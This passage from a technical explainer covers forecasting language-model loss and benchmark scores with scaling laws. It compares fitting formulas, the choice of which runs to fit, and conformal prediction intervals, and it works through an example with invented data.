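A family-specific slope describes Gemma-2 better than a single efficiency factor does. On common-sense tasks, going from the 2B to the 9B model multiplied compute by 16 but equivalent Llama-2 compute by only 3.7. Extending that trend to the 27B model gives a forecast of 0.90. The original law forecast 0.94 and the real score was 0.84, so the error falls from 10 points to 6. But the slope is partly an artefact, because the method assumes one training recipe per family and Gemma-2 has two, one with distillation and one without.

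Ruan and colleagues fitted their method to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2-7B, then used it to predict 30 that had more. On four tasks that earlier work had described as improving suddenly with scale, capability predicted the stronger models' scores much better than compute did. For two of those tasks, they used an even lower compute cutoff. They also published predictions in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama-3.1-405B, and the predictions were good.

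Unlike an ordinary scaling law, these forecasts require the new model's scores on other benchmarks. A forecaster who had seen Gemma-2-2B match Llama-2-13B on arithmetic and translation would have expected it to do so on common sense too, but one who knew only its compute would not. To forecast a model that doesn't exist yet, the forecaster has to estimate θ and ν from earlier models in its family and assume that the developer hasn't changed the training recipe.

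Later work suggests that much of a model family's apparent efficiency comes from training that prepares it for the test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared Pythia, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 on MMLU and GSM8K. Qwen 1.5 looked clearly the most efficient, and Pythia did no better than chance on MMLU at any size. After all three families received the same fine-tuning, they followed similar trends.

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) extended the comparison to 61 models and 24 benchmarks, fine-tuning every model on each benchmark's training questions. Average agreement between model rankings on different benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, where 1 means identical rankings. A single pattern then accounted for 86% of the variation in scores. The paper concludes that the smaller patterns in ordinary benchmark results may largely reflect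 which tasks each model had practised.

Fine-tuning all models equally therefore makes it easier to predict what a model could achieve after adaptation. Forecasts of scores straight after release still need separate constants for each model family, because those scores also reflect how the developer prepared the model.

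## What makes an extrapolation more reliable, and can its error be known beforehand?

Adding models to a fit, even small ones, usually makes its forecasts more reliable. The choice of formula also matters, especially for models with an unusual ratio of tokens to parameters. The remaining error is harder to know in advance, because the usual error estimates assume that the formula still holds outside the fitting range.

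### Which runs to fit

The broadest evidence comes from Choshen and colleagues, who backtested scaling laws on more than 40 published model families. They varied the number and size of the models in each fit, and how much of each training run they used.

They call five models a safe minimum. A single unusual model can distort a small fit, and adding more models reduces its effect, even if they are no larger. For the same reason, they recommend training models of several sizes rather than repeating one size from different random starting points.

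Including models closer in size to the target generally helped, but the effect was neither strong nor consistent. In the GPT-3, Gopher and OPT families, the four smallest models were enough to predict the largest to within 10%. The gap in size mattered more when the fit had less data. In one experiment, Choshen and colleagues took the constants for model size from another study and estimated the rest from a single model in the new family. For the 175-billion-parameter OPT model, the error was 37% when they used a model a twentieth of its size, 25% with one about a thirteenth and 15% with one about a sixth.

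They also found that losses recorded during training improve a fit, as long as the fit leaves out the first 10 billion tokens of each run. Including those tokens pushed the error above 15% for some families, such as OPT and Pythia, and dropping them brought it down to between 4% and 10%. But the test favours this approach, because the targets were checkpoints from the last 70% of the largest model's training, so many of them were unfinished models too. Li and colleagues found that checkpoints from the middle of training only sometimes made their fits more stable.

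Choshen and colleagues' best error was typically 4%, while assuming that the target would do no better than the best model in the fit gave an average error of 18%. They regard 4% as roughly the best anyone should expect, since random starting points alone can change the loss by nearly as much. Marin's error of 0.2% on Delphi shows that a controlled recipe can do much better, so the 4% is better read as describing the public models that Choshen and colleagues had.

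The model size that is hardest to predict from the others is often the most useful one to keep when fitting a scaling law. To find unusual models that could be removed, Choshen and colleagues left out each model size in turn and predicted it from the rest. In 58% of cases, removing the size that was hardest to predict gave a worse forecast for the real target than removing any other size did.

They also used each family's largest models to predict the losses of its smallest, a downward test that the small-model studies lacked. The small models' losses were usually predictable as long as the fit included several models and at least 30% to 40% of their training.

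The runs should also cover a range of token-to-parameter ratios. Li and colleagues refitted the Chinchilla form twice, once using only models with at most 18 tokens per parameter and once using only models with at least 22. Above 10^22 FLOPs, the predicted optimal ratio was below 18 in the first fit and above 22 in the second, so each prediction stayed within the range of ratios used to fit it.

### Which formula to fit

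The table compares the Chinchilla form with three alternatives.

| Formula | Predicted loss | Fitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | E + A/N^α + B/D^β | 5 |
| Broken power law, one break | E + b × x^(−c₀) × [1 + (x/d)^(1/f)]^(−c₁f) | 6 |
| Skaling | E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k | 6 |
| Saturating form | E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c × N^γ/D^δ | 8 |

The broken power law uses a single measure of scale, x, such as compute. The exponent is c₀ well below the break at x = d and c₀ + c₁ well above it. The parameter f sets how gradual the change is. A break that lies beyond the largest run cannot be located from the data.

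*Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) found that the Chinchilla form was accurate in the middle of a grid of model sizes and token counts but off by several percent at the corners, where models had far too much or too little data for their size. In the Chinchilla form, extra data lowers the loss by the same amount whatever the size of the model. The paper's own formula, also called Skaling, removes this restriction by adding a constant, k. The formula is the same as the Chinchilla form when k is 1, and larger models gain more from the same data when k is below 1.

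For example, suppose k is 0.5 and extra training reduces the data term from 0.20 to 0.09. For a small model with a size term of 0.16, the loss above the floor falls by 0.10, from √0.36 to √0.25. For a larger model with a size term of 0.05, it falls by 0.13, from √0.25 to √0.14. Under the Chinchilla form, the loss would fall by 0.11 for both models.

The saturating form in *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) corrects the Chinchilla form's prediction of infinite loss for models with almost no training. As h grows, the predicted loss approaches L₀ and cannot exceed it. L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, so it needs no fitting. The formula also separates the unique training tokens, D, from the total tokens processed, T, which is larger when training repeats data. The last term in h represents overfitting, which happens when a model is too large for its unique data.

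Both papers tested their formulas on runs left out of the fit. Several tests used Farseer, a public grid of 404 training runs that shares its name with a nine-constant formula. The errors for Skaling are average percentage errors, while those for the saturating form are root-mean-square errors in the logarithm of the loss, which are close to percentage errors when small.

| New formula | Data | Held-out runs | Error, Chinchilla form | Error, new formula |
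|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skaling | Farseer | 8 most expensive at each of 14 token-to-parameter ratios | 2.34% | 0.60% |
| Skaling | Farseer | 7 larger runs | 2.46% | 2.31% |
| Skaling | Meta's own grid | 3 larger runs | 5.17% | 0.70% |
| Skaling | Hoffmann and colleagues' | Largest models | 1.16% | 1.28% |
| Saturating | Hoffmann and colleagues' | Most expensive 10% | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| Saturating | Farseer | Most expensive 10% | 2.2% | 0.5% |
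| Saturating | Porian and colleagues' | Most expensive 10% | 9.8% | 6.3% |
| Saturating | Small models trained on simple stories | Most expensive 10% | 16.7% | 18.3% |

Skaling's best-known result is in the first row, where the Chinchilla form's error is 3.9 times Skaling's. Videau and colleagues held out the runs that used the most compute separately at each ratio, so some held-out runs may have used less compute than runs at other ratios that were included in the fit. A developer who always uses the same ratio may not need Skaling. For ratios near the optimum, a compute-only law fitted separately at each ratio had an error of 0.77%, compared with 0.88% for Skaling.

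Skaling's advantage almost disappears on the seven larger Farseer runs, which are the harder test. On Meta's grid, the advantage is very large at about ten times the highest compute in the grid, but only three runs support this. On Hoffmann and colleagues' data, the fitted k is closer to 1, and the two formulas perform about equally well.

The saturating form beat every rival in 16 of 18 tests across nine data sets, but most of these were short extrapolations. Even the seven larger Farseer runs used only 1.7 to 5.4 times the compute of the largest run in Bryant and Liu's fit. The part of the formula that helped also differed between data sets. On Porian and colleagues' small models, removing the ceiling L₀ raised the error from 6.3% back to 9.8%, while removing the overfitting term made no difference. On Hoffmann and colleagues' data, removing the ceiling barely changed the error, but removing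 the overfitting term raised it from 0.8% to 2.1%. Those runs did not repeat any data, and the fitted term barely depended on model size, so despite its name it was acting as a second power law in the number of tokens.

Broken power laws did badly in Bryant and Liu's comparison, with an error of 6.7% on the runs by Hoffmann and colleagues that used the most compute. But the fitted laws also had an error of 6.4% on the runs they were fitted to, because a single measure of scale cannot capture both model size and data. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about whether allowing a break in the curve helps when the ratio of tokens to parameters is fixed.

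### The risk of extra constants

Adding a constant to a formula can't make its best possible fit worse, because the constant can always take the value that restores the simpler formula. But some of the improvement in fit may come from matching random variation between runs. Nearby data limit the resulting error inside the fitting range but not outside it, so a constant that removed a tiny residual can greatly change the forecast. This probably happened with Krajewski and colleagues' broken power law for benchmark scores, which fitted better than the simple law but forecast worse.

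When Videau and colleagues extrapolated to longer training, the nine-constant Farseer formula was less accurate than the Chinchilla form. Its errors were 4.1% on the Farseer data and 4.5% on Meta's grid, compared with 2.0% and 1.4% for the Chinchilla form. It also predicted runs inside the grid less accurately, which suggests that good values for its constants were hard to find. On the test at fixed token-to-parameter ratios, however, it did much better than the Chinchilla form, with an error of 0.80%.

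The number of constants is therefore a poor guide by itself to how reliably a formula extrapolates. Skaling has only one more constant than the Chinchilla form, and Bryant and Liu found that removing one of their exponents left forecasts for language models about as good or slightly better. Choshen and colleagues suspect that even the Chinchilla form has more freedom than it needs, since three combinations of its five constants account for over 99% of their variation across model families.

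A good forecast also doesn't show that the constants are right. On Meta's grid, the fitted floor was 1.75 with the Chinchilla form and 1.14 with Skaling, yet both formulas predicted held-out runs inside the grid to within 1%. Videau and colleagues explain that k and the floor can offset each other, and that none of their runs is large enough to distinguish their effects. The choice of formula also affects how developers would split compute between model size and training data. At 2 × 10^25 FLOPs, almost a thousand times the compute of the largest Farseer run, the recommended ratio is about 380 tokens per parameter with the Chinchilla fit and between 20 and 40 with the Skaling fit.

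### Why ordinary intervals are too narrow

An ordinary confidence interval measures how precisely the data determine the formula's constants if the formula is correct. The earlier calculation of how noise tilts a fitted line relied on the same condition. If the real trend bends outside the fitting range, the interval does not include the resulting error.

Bootstrapping has the same weakness. In a bootstrap, the researcher draws many random samples from the runs, refits the law to each and reports the spread of the forecasts. Bryant and Liu point out that this spread leaves out the variation of new results around the fitted curve. It also leaves out any error shared by all the fits, such as one caused by a formula of the wrong shape. Adding runs narrows the spread, even if the forecasts are centred on the wrong value.

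*Conformalized Scaling Laws* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) found that, in a simulation based on the Pythia models, standard 95% intervals had only 61% "joint" coverage at compute levels outside the fitting range. If "joint" means that every held-out point had to fall inside its interval, even perfect 95% intervals would have less than 95% coverage. With three independent points, for example, they would have 86%. That could explain part of the shortfall, but probably not all of it.

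### Conformal intervals

The alternative they propose, conformal prediction, sets the width of the interval from errors the law has actually made. The basic version works like this:

1. Fit the law to some of the runs and set the others aside for calibration.
2. Predict the loss of each calibration run and record the size of the error in the logarithm of the loss.
3. Sort the errors. For a 90% interval from n errors, take the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 19 errors, this is the 18th smallest.
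4. Apply that error in both directions to the new forecast. If the 18th error is 0.012, a forecast of 2.00 gets an interval from 1.976 to 2.024.

This works because, if the new run is of the same kind as the calibration runs, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20 errors, so it has an 18 in 20 chance of being no larger than the 18th calibration error. The scaling law doesn't have to be correct for this to hold. A bad law makes larger calibration errors, which widen the interval.

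In Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's simulation, conformal intervals with a target coverage of 90% achieved 89.7%. They also prove that the method has the stated coverage for any fitted scaling law, without assumptions about how the errors are distributed. But *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Image Regression Models* (2026) notes that the standard guarantee requires the data to be exchangeable. This means every ordering of the runs is equally likely, so the new run can't differ systematically from the others.

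Extrapolation breaks this condition, because the new run has more compute than all the others. If errors grow steadily with compute, the new run's error will be larger than all 19 calibration errors, and the "90%" interval will miss the true value every time. The result on simulated data shows that the method can work outside the calibration range but does not guarantee that it will.

Bryant and Liu reduce the problem by calibrating on extrapolations. They sort the runs by compute, fit the law to the 40% that used the least, and record its errors on the rest. They then repeat this with the cut-off raised in steps of 5 percentage points, up to 85%. The 5th and 95th percentiles of the errors set the limits of a 90% interval. Because they keep the signs of the errors, a law that usually predicts too high a loss gets an interval that extends further downwards.

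These errors are much more relevant to a forecast, but they are not exchangeable with the new forecast's error. The runs with the most compute appear in the calibration set up to ten times, once for each cut-off, so a few unusual runs can determine the interval's width. The method also pools short and long extrapolations, although the new run may require a longer extrapolation than any of them. A forecaster could scale the errors by distance, much as *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Image Regression Models* describes widening intervals where uncertainty is higher. That would help only if errors kept growing with distance in the same way beyond the largest run.

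A forecaster can estimate an extrapolation's error beforehand, but only by assuming that the extrapolation will resemble earlier ones. They can at least check whether those were accurate.

### Checking a forecast before relying on it

A sensible procedure is to hold out the largest runs, plot the residuals against compute, refit the law over shorter ranges, and publish the forecast before the new run finishes. Suppose a researcher has trained seven models with one recipe and wants to predict the loss of a run at 10^22 FLOPs, ten times the compute of the largest of the seven. The losses below come from the invented curve used earlier, 1.70 + 0.60 × (C / 10^20)^(−0.15), with random errors of up to 0.005 added.

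| Compute (FLOPs) | Loss |
|---|---|
| 10^18 | 2.901 |
| 3.2 × 10^18 | 2.704 |
| 10^19 | 2.543 |
| 3.2 × 10^19 | 2.417 |
| 10^20 | 2.302 |
| 3.2 × 10^20 | 2.201 |
| 10^21 | 2.128 |

The researcher holds out the two largest runs and fits three curves to the other five.

| Curve | Constants | Average misfit to the five runs | Residual at 3.2 × 10^20 | Residual at 10^21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law without a floor | 2 | 0.016 | +0.042 | +0.090 |
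| Power law with a floor | 3 | 0.002 | −0.014 | −0.013 |
| Fourth-degree polynomial in log compute | 5 | 0 | +0.050 | +0.234 |

The polynomial passes exactly through all five runs and gives the worst forecasts. At 10^22 FLOPs, it predicts a loss of 0.67, far below the family's floor of 1.70.

Even without held-out runs, a plot of the residuals against compute would have shown that a power law without a floor was the wrong form. From the smallest of the five runs to the largest, its residuals are +0.024, −0.013, −0.022, −0.005 and +0.016. They are positive at both ends and negative in the middle, so the real trend is flattening relative to the fitted line. The usual 95% prediction interval for this line at 10^22 FLOPs is 1.71 to 1.93, which excludes the true value of 2.00. With a floor, the residuals are +0.001, −0.001, −0.002, +0.004 and −0.002, and show no clear pattern.

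The researcher then refits the power law with a floor over shorter and longer ranges, to see how its forecasts change.

| Largest run in the fit | Fitted floor | Forecast for 10^20 | Forecast for 3.2 × 10^20 | Forecast for 10^21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 × 10^19 | 1.90 | 2.314 | 2.232 | 2.167 |
| 10^20 | 1.80 | (fitted) | 2.215 | 2.141 |
| 3.2 × 10^20 | 1.71 | (fitted) | (fitted) | 2.125 |
| *Observed loss* | | 2.302 | 2.201 | 2.128 |

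The forecasts for 10^21 FLOPs improve as the fitted range grows, but the estimated floor still changes, so the researcher shouldn't treat it as a measured property of the models. Two of these forecasts extrapolate to ten times the largest compute in the fit, as the forecast for the planned run does, and they were too high by 0.031 and 0.013.

The law fitted to all seven runs predicts a loss of 2.007 at 10^22 FLOPs. Dropping the smallest run, in case the smallest models were badly tuned, changes the forecast only to 2.001, so that run has little influence. A reasonable published forecast would be 2.007, with a likely error of up to about 0.03. The actual loss is more likely to fall below the forecast than above it. Two earlier errors are too few for a 90% interval, since the basic conformal method needs at least nine and Bryant and Liu's version needs 19.

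All these checks would miss a problem that begins above 10^21 FLOPs. If the recipe's learning-rate rule stopped working there and raised the loss by 0.05, the results of the seven runs would not change.

Publishing the forecast before the result is known stops the researcher from later changing the formula or dropping inconvenient runs. The data and fitting method should be published with the forecast, because small choices in the fit can change the law. When Li and colleagues refitted the reconstructed Chinchilla data, starting the optimiser from Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants gave almost the same law, but a search from 4,500 starting points found one that fitted better. Of the 51 papers Li and colleagues surveyed, only 28 described how they fitted the curve, and 19 provided their analysis code.
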